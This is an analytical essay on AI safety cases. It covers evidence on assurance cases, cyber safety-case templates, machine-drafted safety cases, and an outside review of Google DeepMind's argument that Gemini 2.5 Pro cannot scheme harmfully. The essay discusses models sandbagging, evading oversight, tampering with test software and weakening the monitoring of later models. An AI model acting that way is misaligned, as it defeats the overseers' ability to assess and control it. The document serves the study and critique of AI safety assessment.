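Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed people who had contributed to real assurance cases. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security. The researchers asked which methods practitioners use to judge how much to trust a case's claims, and what keeps them from using them. Many such methods exist, but little was known about their use, even though industry had widely adopted assurance cases.

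### NASA's review of what it means to "work"

NASA sponsored a more general assessment. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) first described twelve uses of assurance cases in various fields. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they examined seven claims about the benefits, using published case studies and interviews with experts. Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, a presentation for the American research organisation MITRE, summarises their findings:

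| Claim about assurance cases | Finding |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, in history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information more effectively | True, but the rigour they often need makes them less accessible |
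| They meet modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex and innovative systems |
| They offer an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical, robust way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

These findings are favourable but provide little evidence about scrutiny. The first claim is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can blame any failed case on an unsuitable setting. None of the seven claims addresses whether reviewers reject dangerous systems more often or engineers fix more designs. The claim about due diligence could be true even of pure paperwork, since a thick file may help a company show that it took care whether or not anyone used the file to make the system safer.

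Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the results come entirely from existing literature and interviewees' reports about their own work. The literature contained very little systematic evidence. The review therefore shows that experienced people think well of the method, but it does not measure the method's effects.

Winstead recommends checklists where they are adequate, because a company can be confident of completing them on time. He considers them adequate for established technology with a simple design and limited consequences if it fails. Frontier AI has none of these features, so his advice favours safety cases for it. That advice is an engineer's judgement, and nobody has tested it on AI.

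### The experiment nobody has reported

An obvious test would be to give some reviewers a structured argument and others the same evidence as prose or a checklist. Few, if any, such comparisons exist. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to judging safety cases, and supporters of confidence formulas have relied mostly on examples. Which format works best for a safety case is also a matter of opinion. Four of the nine people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed found argument diagrams easy to understand, while *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined*, a NASA document, proposes text and table formats for readers who struggle with them.

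An experiment could start with a dozen systems, half of them with a serious flaw that specialists had agreed on beforehand. For each system, the researchers would prepare a structured safety case, a prose report and a completed checklist with the test results attached. They would randomly assign reviewers to the formats, give everyone the same amount of time, and ask them to list problems and approve or reject the system. They would also need to count rejections of sound systems, because otherwise a format that made reviewers reject everything would appear to work perfectly.

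A study comparing reviewers who use safety cases with reviewers who use checklists would need far more people than the interviews did. If reviewers with a checklist approved half of the flawed systems and reviewers with a safety case approved 35%, the study would need about 170 reviewers per format, each judging one flawed system, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each reviewer to judge several systems would reduce that number.

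The reviewers should also face pressure to approve. Volunteers lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary product, unlike employees whose colleagues are waiting to launch a real one. The researchers could tell half the reviewers that the launch date had already been announced, and see whether a structured argument helped them resist that pressure or gave them a respectable reason to approve.

This experiment would test only readers, not authors. To learn whether writing a safety case improves a system, researchers would have to compare teams that wrote one with teams that did something else. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline such a study for aircraft software, comparing a structured safety case, a log showing that every hazard is low or tolerable, and the standard certification paperwork. The researchers would assess how well engineers understood how their software could contribute to hazards,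 then count software-caused safety events over five years.

They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make almost no difference to familiar wheel-braking software but reduce safety events in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, the long record of safety cases in established industries could understate their value for new technology. But they doubt that managers would pay to assure one system in several ways, and think that controlling the conditions too tightly would make the results unrealistic. They consider case studies of real projects more feasible. The experiment on reviewers avoids most of this expense because it needs only documents and the reviewers' time.

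### Evidence from frontier AI

The email survey on the forum LessWrong, which supplied some of Clymer's views in the discussion of theory, is too small to show what AI researchers think. Its author thanks only two people for replying by email, Clymer and an anonymous expert. The other opinions, including Greenblatt's, came from published work.

The two respondents disagreed about whether developers can already write comprehensive safety cases. Clymer thinks they can for current models, but doesn't think publishing the cases is worth the work. The anonymous expert thinks it is much harder, because general-purpose models have so many uses that developers would need many separate cases, the models change quickly, and nobody can see clearly how they work. The expert answered "Yes" when asked whether safety cases would have a strong positive influence, and said elsewhere that developers who want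 to deploy a possibly unsafe model should have to explain why it is safe enough. Neither respondent reported that writing a safety case had changed a release.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues take a more direct approach and propose examining the person making the decision. In their method, published in August 2026, the developer first extends the safety case to explain why the available understanding is sufficient. For instance, the developer must identify the simplifications in the argument and show that they are accurate enough for this decision.

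The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", which is itself a small safety case. Its top-level claim is that this person understands enough to decide. The statement covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision and not some other. For each subject, the decision-maker has to be able to do five things:

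- trace the reasoning
- explain it in their own words
- predict what would happen if something changed
- challenge it
- say how it would have to be revised

Decision-makers may rely on a specialist instead of understanding everything personally, if they say so and justify it. They also list whatever they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive deciding on Larch could leave the scoring of the hacking tasks to others, but would need to understand why it matters that testers stopped after an hour. Possible tests include defending the safety case without help from an AI system and responding to a plausible AI-written answer that contains a logical flaw. Tests like these would probably have shown that the representative QinetiQ sent to the critical Nimrod meeting was poorly briefed.

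The authors tried the method on two examples, playing the roles themselves. One was a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, where the danger was that the agent might be scheming. The other, chosen because the uncertainty and stakes are much higher, was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The authors report that the analysis led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, the effect that advocates of early safety cases hope for.

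The tests of understanding were not given to any decision-maker, so nobody knows whether they are practical or can distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared performance. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author, also created the method and helped develop the safety case approach behind it, so outsiders should repeat the exercise. The statement covers five abilities for each of four subjects, which makes twenty boxes to fill. If an assistant drafts the answers and no examiner can fail the chief executive, the statement could become another document that people sign without reading.

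### Looking for box-ticking in the records

Interviews can show how box-ticking happens, but not how common it is. If none of nine randomly chosen practitioners admitted to it, up to about 28% of the profession could still be doing it, at 95% confidence. The real samples were not random, and people who accept an invitation to discuss safety cases probably care about them more than most. An engineer also has little reason to tell a researcher that a signed document was worthless. Others may not realise that their work was worthless, as with the sincere but uninformative work that Rae and Alexander described.

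Searching documents for fallacies doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own work, but a finished safety case shows little about how people used it. Drafting the case may have led engineers to fix a serious fault, even if the final version is weak. They may also have finished a flawless case only after the decision to launch.

Project records would be better evidence. Researchers could compare drafts with the design changes that followed, check how often reviewers returned a case and what changed before they accepted it, and find out whether the launch date had already been set. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want this kind of observation inside real organisations. One useful result they imagine is a search of several organisations that finds no evidence that an accident or incident ever changed the main structure of a safety case. AI developers already hold equivalent records for their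 own releases, and outside researchers would need to see the failed drafts as well as the published reports.

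## Templates and machine-drafted safety cases

A template is a reusable outline of a safety case, with blanks that a developer fills in for each new system. Tim Kelly listed forcing new problems into a structure that a reviewer accepted last time as one of the traps for safety cases, and templates make this the normal way to work. Researchers have published several templates for AI, and language models can now help to fill them in. How much this matters depends on which blanks the developer still has to think about.

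### The 2024 template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument that is similar to Larch's but more detailed. Its top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They gave no probability for this claim because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate one. They divided attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which AI might make possible.

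For conventional attacks, the developer works through four steps:

1. **Risk models.** Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but little security knowledge uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. It has to test at least the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
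2. **Proxy tasks.** These are safe substitutes for real attacks, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The developer sets a threshold score for each set of tasks, ideally after measuring how well people at each skill level do without the model.
3. **Evaluation set-up.** The model can attempt the tasks alone or with a tester's help, or people can attempt them with the model's help.
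4. **Results.** The developer reports a score below the apprentice threshold and argues that testers got as much out of the model as the attacker would. They must have tried hard enough with prompts, tools and extra training, and the model must not have been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

A developer cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it offers evidence that it monitors for them, a plan to revise the safety case and a plan to take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues found an argument missing from this branch. Another weakness is that all three items are process evidence, and a developer could attach the same documents to every safety case it writes.

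Goemans and colleagues also list eight defeaters, including that evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked a panel of 50 experts, all simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely each defeater was to hold. The panel rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model could get past the extra training meant to reveal its abilities. If the 73% is right, the chance that none of the eight holds is at most 27%.

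A small model's guesses about a template are poor measurements, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected developers to resolve most of these doubts. But resolving them is most of the work of making a safety case. A developer who only copied the list would publish an argument with eight unanswered reasons to reject it.

### Which blanks need new thinking

| Part of the template | Can the developer reuse its last answer? |
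|---|---|
| Top-level claim, and the division into conventional and novel attacks | Yes, word for word |
| Risk models | Only if the easiest attacks are still beyond the model and no new kind of attacker has appeared |
| Monitoring and shutdown plans | Mostly, but not if the company lets people download the model, because it cannot recall the copies |
| Proxy tasks and thresholds | Until the model gains a feature that the tasks do not exercise, or attackers change their methods |
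| Test scores | No, but running the same test again takes little thought |
| Evidence that testers got the most out of the model | No, because the best methods keep changing |
| Statements that the argument leaves nothing out | The wording yes, the reasons no |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The template states at several points that its breakdown is complete, and Goemans and colleagues leave three of these statements as assumptions without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel, but the other two could be false. One of those is that proxy tasks are adequate if the choice of tasks and the threshold are adequate. The other is that the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score are weak effort by testers and sandbagging by the model. If the next model's score could be misleadingly low for some other reason, the reused sentence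 would be false, but its wording wouldn't show it.

The inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability tests as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but as weak evidence for more powerful systems. They expect a model that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities, so its developer would need to base the safety case on safeguards instead. A company that has filled in the inability template for three models will be tempted to use it for the fourth, and the easiest way to do so is to pick tasks that the fourth model fails.

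### The proposal for reusable parts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending templates to all kinds of AI systems. In traditional engineering, experts write a new safety case for each project. The paper argues that this does not scale to AI, because models change too quickly and the teams writing the cases often have no formal experience of them. It proposes a library of reusable modules, each linking a type of claim to a suitable argument and kinds of evidence. To reuse a module, a team replaces only the specific claim and the evidence.

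Inexperienced teams may well do better with an outline than with a blank page. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often did not define how much risk was acceptable, did not consistently state how good their evidence had to be, and seldom connected their claims to monitoring after release. Their templates therefore require a threshold or a comparison system where the argument uses one, criteria for the evidence, and a list of events that trigger a new review. If a team leaves the threshold blank, readers can at least see that it is missing.

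But the library also includes an argument that amounts to checkbox compliance: the system follows the company's safety framework, and nothing that follows the framework is unacceptably risky. The argument depends on the second premise, which would be the same for every model the company releases. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable, but with this argument a developer can simply assert that it does.

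An example from Lee and colleagues shows how a team can fill in a threshold without making the argument easier to refute. In a government pilot scheme, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. Since no bid has a correct score, the claim is that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI. The limit was 5%. One passage gives the measured difference as −0.2%, but another gives it as 2.8%, which is the inconsistency rate for the person and the AI.

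Both figures pass, so the slip did not affect the conclusion. If the limit applies to the difference, as the formula implies, a pair with 7.9% inconsistency would also have passed, even though that is more than two and a half times the inconsistency between two people. Agreement is also a weak test of quality, because an AI that made the same mistakes as the human reviewer would often agree with them.

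### A checklist of doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contains the tick-box table of common doubts mentioned in the discussion of Leveson's objection. Its 19 entries fall into four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and cognitive biases. Each entry pairs a question with an example. In the example of circular reasoning, a team notices that the designers of its evaluation assumed AI systems lack the ability in question. In the example of shifting definitions, "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the argument's top-level claim than in the evidence below it.

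Some of the questions are much easier to tick than others. A team can satisfy "Have you acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable?" with one sentence that would suit any model. But one of the examples is a team that includes a threat nobody discusses in the literature, which a reviewer can look for. Several other examples describe a change, such as doubling the time allowed for checking a scoring rule. A column headed "What did you change?" would therefore be harder to fill in without thinking than a column for ticks, though a team could still invent small changes.

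Barrett, Fox and colleagues intended the checklist as one part of a larger review. The team that writes the safety case uses it in its own review sessions, along with exercises in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask why. The internal and external challengers then examine the case. The paper cites a survey in which some experts warned that without thorough external evaluation, a safety case might become a "box-checking exercise".

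*Defeater Cards* offers a more demanding format. Besides the reason for dismissing a doubt, the safety case writer records the assumptions behind that judgement and how badly the doubt could damage the argument. The paper warns that people can also manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an illusion of rigour.

### Whether accepted arguments should become rules

Once reviewers have accepted the same argument several times, a regulator could turn it into a fixed requirement. Clymer and colleagues recommend such "hard standards" because judging a whole safety case may not be objective, and a clear requirement makes it easier to hold developers to account. They give an example from aviation, where a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. Developers would also benefit, because they can prepare for a known test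 a year ahead but cannot predict a reviewer's judgement. It is unclear how far Clymer and colleagues would go, since they write "where appropriate" in their summary but "to the greatest extent possible" in the main text.

Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are "rigid and static", whereas engineers revise a safety case throughout a system's life. Goal-setting regulation also lets each developer make the argument that suits its own system, and a fixed rule would take away that freedom.

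The two sides are closer than this suggests. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for particular hazards, like those carmakers follow. Clymer and colleagues want every hard standard to come with the argument behind it. Their example is a rule Anthropic adopted in 2023, which requires the company to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument is that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if the company secures the weights and monitors what the model does on its servers.

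Anyone who reads that argument can see its limits, which are not visible in the rule. The argument covers only a model acting alone, but a model that cannot copy itself might still help a person attack a power grid. If models learned to evade monitoring, the argument would fail and the regulator would know to change the rule.

Hard standards therefore seem best for things that change slowly, such as how to protect model weights or the minimum effort testers must make. They are a poor way to specify a list of hacking tasks. Anthropic's decision to stop specifying its tests in advance supports Feakins and colleagues on this point.

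### Drafting and criticism by machine

No published experiment seems to have compared people who write safety cases with and without a standard argument pattern. Researchers have instead studied language models. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) had models fill in the patterns, and *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies AI agents to cases that show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Automation is attractive because writing a large case by hand can take months, and one for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025).

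Language models can also look for flaws. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one claim at a time, and asked it for defeaters. One case concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. Although the model received no other information about the systems, it fully identified more than half of these defeaters, partly identified over a third, and missed 17.

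The model was worst at questioning unstated assumptions. One claim was that the collider's protection system would respond properly to the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not. In an AI safety case, the equivalent question is whether Larch's ten hacking tasks are the right ones to use.

For the drone, GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible doubts that the analysts had overlooked, including that birds might attack it, which does happen. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched. The study does not report how many, so it is unclear how much a person would have to read to find the useful ones.

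Yu and colleagues had four models review four assurance cases. The best, DeepSeek-R1, correctly flagged that a drug pump's safety case gave no support for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same gap but also wrongly flagged a second claim as unsupported, apparently because both claims had the label G3. All four models sometimes missed claims that were openly marked as unfinished.

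The models also gave the cases different quality scores. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because most scores were near the middle of the range and the statistic is low when scores vary little. All these models are much weaker than current ones, so error rates are probably lower today.

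Even with better models, someone will still have to decide which doubts about a safety case matter. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed little when they judged machine-generated doubts, or "defeaters". The people who scored GPT-3.5's answers agreed well, but they had the easier job of matching its suggestions to an existing list. The 2026 paper proposes automatic scoring, which is more consistent but could still be wrong, and it is hard to say what the right score would be when experts disagree.

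### Effort as a signal

A long, careful document used to suggest that its authors had worked hard, but it is weaker evidence of that when drafting is easy. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and all of those produce a convincing-looking safety case. If only 30% of careless developers can do the same, a convincing document raises the chance that its developer is careful from 50% to 77%. If AI tools let 95% of careless developers do it, the chance rises only to 51%, and the document's appearance is almost worthless as evidence.

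The effort put into a safety case was never a reliable sign of its substance, as the Nimrod's slow and costly safety case showed. Reviewers lose little to machine drafting if they already ignored polish and looked for evidence that a language model cannot produce by writing. Such evidence includes measurements of how well people perform without the model under review, raw logs from a week of testing, and objections signed by a named outsider.

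Models can also criticize safety cases with little human effort, which makes up for some of the loss. A regulator with few staff can now get a first list of doubts about every safety case it receives, and a careless developer can no longer rely on parts of its case going unread. But people still have to investigate the doubts. If a model generates 200 and each takes an engineer half an hour, the work takes 100 hours. A developer can also run the critic privately and reword the case until no complaints remain. The regulator then learns very little when the same critic finds no problems. The developer can also publish the weakest doubts with rebuttals, which takes almost no effort.

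Machine criticism is therefore more useful when the person using it is outside the company, uses a different model from the one that drafted the case, and can demand the underlying evidence. Gohar and colleagues note in their 2025 classification of defeaters that older software tools mostly check structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence, and give limited help with content. A well-structured safety case without substance would pass such a check.

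### A complete safety case that proves nothing

Suppose Larch's developer builds a successor, Larch 2, and fills in the cyber template:

- Top-level claim: deploying Larch 2 does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- Risk model: Larch 2 cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level in attacks on critical infrastructure. Evidence: outside specialists approved this list of attacks.
- Proxy tasks: the tasks and threshold are adequate. Evidence: the specialists' report.
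- Result: Larch 2 scored below the threshold. Evidence: the test report.
- Testing effort: testers got the most out of the model. Evidence: an audit found that they followed company guidelines.
- Novel attacks: the company will detect and respond to them. Evidence: its monitoring policy and emergency plan.
- Defeater: evaluators may have picked tasks that Larch 2 does badly. Answer: the specialists approved the tasks.

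Every claim has evidence, and the defeater has an answer. But the specialists wrote their report about the first Larch, which could only chat. Larch 2 can run programs and work for days without supervision. The testers left those features off, as the company guidelines allowed, so their score is accurate only for a version that nobody is going to release. The developer could have produced the rest of the document by replacing one name with another.

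Three additions would give this safety case a way to fail:

1. **A hazard specific to the system.** "A non-expert could leave Larch 2 running for a week to search a water company's network for a way in."
2. **A result that would refute the claim.** "The claim is false if Larch 2 breaks into our copy of such a network in any of 20 week-long attempts with all its tools enabled."
3. **An expiry condition.** "This safety case lapses after six months, or as soon as we give Larch 2 a new tool. Public access then stops until reviewers accept a new one."

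The second addition also lets a reviewer calculate how high the true success rate could be. If all 20 attempts fail, it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the reviewer could ask for about 300 attempts. Clymer and colleagues would also want easier versions of the task, to show the developer how close Larch 2 came.

The third addition, an expiry date, burdens the company most. Goemans and colleagues already include a plan for revising the safety case in their template, but the model stays available unless somebody decides to withdraw it, and they name the company's reluctance to do that as a defeater. With an expiry date, access ends unless somebody makes the case again. The company could still break its own rule, but it would have to do so openly.

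A language model could draft all three additions in seconds, and a developer could weaken them just as quickly, for example by choosing a practice network that no one could break into. Someone who knows the system and would be glad to see it fail should judge whether the 20 attempts are a fair test.

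## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released that spring. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outsiders later spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence only weakly supports the claims that matter for deployment. They also could not tell whether the safety case had informed any decision to deploy the model.

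### The argument from inability

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues present the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). The case's top-level claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They were thinking of models used inside the company, which might secretly sabotage code, research or people's decisions.

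The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight, and the model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of the setting the model is running in, and a basic level would be enough.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

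The first step in the safety case compares the model with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need as much skill to do so. For situational awareness, the safety case cites what it calls expert consensus.

The second step relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in 50 trials the model never succeeded on eight of the situational awareness tests, and it had low success rates on three of the stealth tests. At 95% confidence, 50 failures out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. A success rate that high would matter little if the model had one chance to cause harm, but more if thousands of employees used it every day.

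The reviewers praised the authors for setting out their argument and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly, and for releasing the tests.

### How the reviewers worked

The team used the method from *Assurance 2.0*, which Bloomfield helped develop. It limits authors to five kinds of argument step and sets conditions for using each. For example, an author who moves from "the model fails our tests" to "the model lacks the ability" has to defend the assumption that the tests are a good proxy for the ability. Reviewers check whether the steps are valid and their premises true, search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and ask whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The goal is to be confident that no credible doubt could still overturn the conclusion.

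Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then divided the work of examining the claim's scope, the system, the routes to harm, the logic and the evidence, and finally wrote counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not see any internal hazard analysis the company may have done.

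Many of the reviewers' main concerns had already come up in their first reading, at least once they combined their notes. Members with more experience of AI testing and safety engineering noticed more. It is therefore hard to say how much the formal method added beyond what six attentive readers would have found anyway, though they had studied the method the week before. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

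### What the claim covered

The reviewers could not establish what the safety case was for and listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The model card, Google's public summary of the model, cites the safety case, but this doesn't show that anyone used it to make a decision. In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk, so under that version a failed argument would have had no fixed consequence.

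The timing does not settle the question either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on its missing safety documentation, and the safety case came out a month later. But Google DeepMind may have had the test results before it released the model.

The claim was also unclear because the safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide where the line was. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Without a threshold, two people could agree on every fact about Gemini and still disagree about whether the claim was true.

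"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A model's errors have very different consequences if it edits software on billions of phones than if it edits research code.

Google DeepMind also did not say what counted as the system. The reviewers modelled it themselves as eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who can shut it down. They say that Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This is a little unfair, because the situational awareness tests ran it as an agent on a Linux computer. But the tests were mostly single sessions, and an assistant that remembers months of work might learn things about the company that it could not work out in one session.

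The safety case also lacked a clear expiry condition. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. Developers were also trying to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, because an assistant that understands its setting is more useful.

### The premise about human oversight

The reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm. Some were indirect. For example, a model might weaken the systems the company would use to check later models, or staff might rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understood their own software. The direct routes included three in which an employee gave a model too much access or checked its work too little. The reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary in those three, so a model could fail all 16 tests and still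 cause the harm.

A safety case about scheming could fairly leave out an accident of this kind, because it does not involve scheming. But the top-level claim did not mention scheming, although the surrounding text did. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The argument therefore depended heavily on one premise: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

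A diagram in the safety case lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. The reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no worked examples, so they looked for counter-examples:

- **CrowdStrike, July 2024.** The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone.
- **Knight Capital, August 2012.** The trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

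In both cases, a person with access to an important system made a change that the usual checks failed to stop, and no one needed exceptional stealth. If an honest mistake can get through, a deliberate change that looks like one might too, and a misaligned model would then need less skill than the argument assumes.

CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and neither happened at Google, which could reply that its own checks are stricter. But Google DeepMind would have to describe those checks to make that reply, and the safety case gave almost no detail about them. The counter-examples therefore show that "default oversight" is not enough reason to think Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, though they don't show that it could.

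The reviewers develop this point in the second of their three counter-cases. AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone can review, and run as many copies that share the same faults. Companies also have commercial reasons to check them less as trust grows. If AI helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the systems it oversees.

### Doubts that the authors left open

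The reviewers examined the safety case's logic and listed 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already identified ten of them, according to the reviewers' labels. For instance, it had acknowledged that a model might act too quickly for its overseers, that the tests might be too narrow, and that the model might have deliberately performed badly.

This candour helped the reviewers, but the authors neither resolved the ten doubts nor estimated how much risk the doubts left. They called the doubts important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, and a decision-maker would have needed to know why. If the authors thought it very unlikely that the model had hidden its abilities, they could have given their reasons and a rough probability for others to dispute.

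The reviewers also objected that the second step treats the model as safe if it lacks either ability. They wanted Google DeepMind to show that it lacked both. The second step is valid if harm requires both abilities, so the reviewers' disagreement is mostly with the first step. For example, a model without situational awareness might still cause harm if its users supply the information it lacks.

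The two halves of the "or" also share a weakness, because a model could have failed both sets of tests on purpose. A reader who is 80% confident in each half can be 96% confident that at least one holds if the two are independent, but perhaps only 80% confident if they are not.

### What the tests supported

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because numerical estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

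| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that its own settings were preventing it from finishing a task, so the eleven amounted to about three different tests. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

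The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests usefully supported the claim and two counted weakly against it. The model's poor result on the remaining test could have been due to bad planning. Google DeepMind judged stealth against people's performance on the same tasks, but it had tested few people and their scores varied widely. According to Barrett and colleagues, who returned to the safety case in August 2026, the comparison with people was reversed on two of the five tasks. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

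Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. A model that lacks these abilities and a capable model that hides them would both fail the tests, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Google DeepMind used no technique to rule this out. It could argue that a model without situational awareness would not know when to underperform, but that assumes the model lacks situational awareness, which the tests were meant to show.

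These problems are the core of the first counter-case, which is against the use of the evaluations. All three counter-cases are arguments that the safety conclusion is unproven, not that it is false, so they fall short of the full countercase that *Assurance 2.0* recommends.

### Why product evidence was not enough

In the third counter-case, Google DeepMind relied almost entirely on product evidence, in the form of test results. The reviewers argue that such evidence can never be enough for a system capable of severe harm, and that the company also needed process evidence about how it manages models, tests and people. They say that aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries never rely on product testing alone. Their argument counts against the view that safety cases are better than checklists because they examine the system rather than completed steps.

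The reviewers identify four gaps in the safety case. A company could test one version of a model and deploy another. Its testing software could be faulty, or the model could have tampered with it. Managers could weaken oversight under commercial pressure. The people who ran the tests or wrote the case might lack the necessary skills.

The first gap is practical. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company ran the stealth and situational awareness tests on "a similar earlier version" of that model. The company relied on other tests to judge that the final version was not materially more capable. That judgment may well be right, but scores on the earlier version can't establish that the two versions are similar enough, so readers have to trust the company's process for deciding this.

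Penny and colleagues called process evidence of this kind "backing evidence". For example, a record of which version the testers used addresses the concern that they tested the wrong one. The third counter-case therefore doesn't justify a return to the checklist, but it does mean that a good safety case will contain many completed steps, which a careless reader could mistake for an argument.

The reviewers' own recommendations carry this risk. They ask developers for a hazard log, numerical risk targets, a classification of how critical the system is, a test plan, an assessment of the remaining risk and much else. Each would have helped the reviewers, but a company could produce all of them and still have no good reason to think its model safe. Some of their criticisms also concern form. One is that the safety case attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining how the evidence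 supports it, though this matters for the stealth tests, where the missing explanation is the weakest part of the reasoning.

### Easier to find, but published anyway

The review is good evidence that a written argument is easier to challenge than a brief verdict. In its technical report, Google gave the same verdict in a few lines, stating that the model scored too low on the tests to reach the threshold. A reader could question the scores but would not learn that the threshold depended on a comparison with human employees. The safety case disclosed that assumption, and outsiders with no special access found a serious objection to it.

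The review is much weaker evidence that writing a safety case makes the writers careful. Google DeepMind's researchers drew the argument as a diagram and published it without defining its central harm and with almost no support for its premise about oversight. Any colleagues who read it before publication either missed these faults or accepted them.

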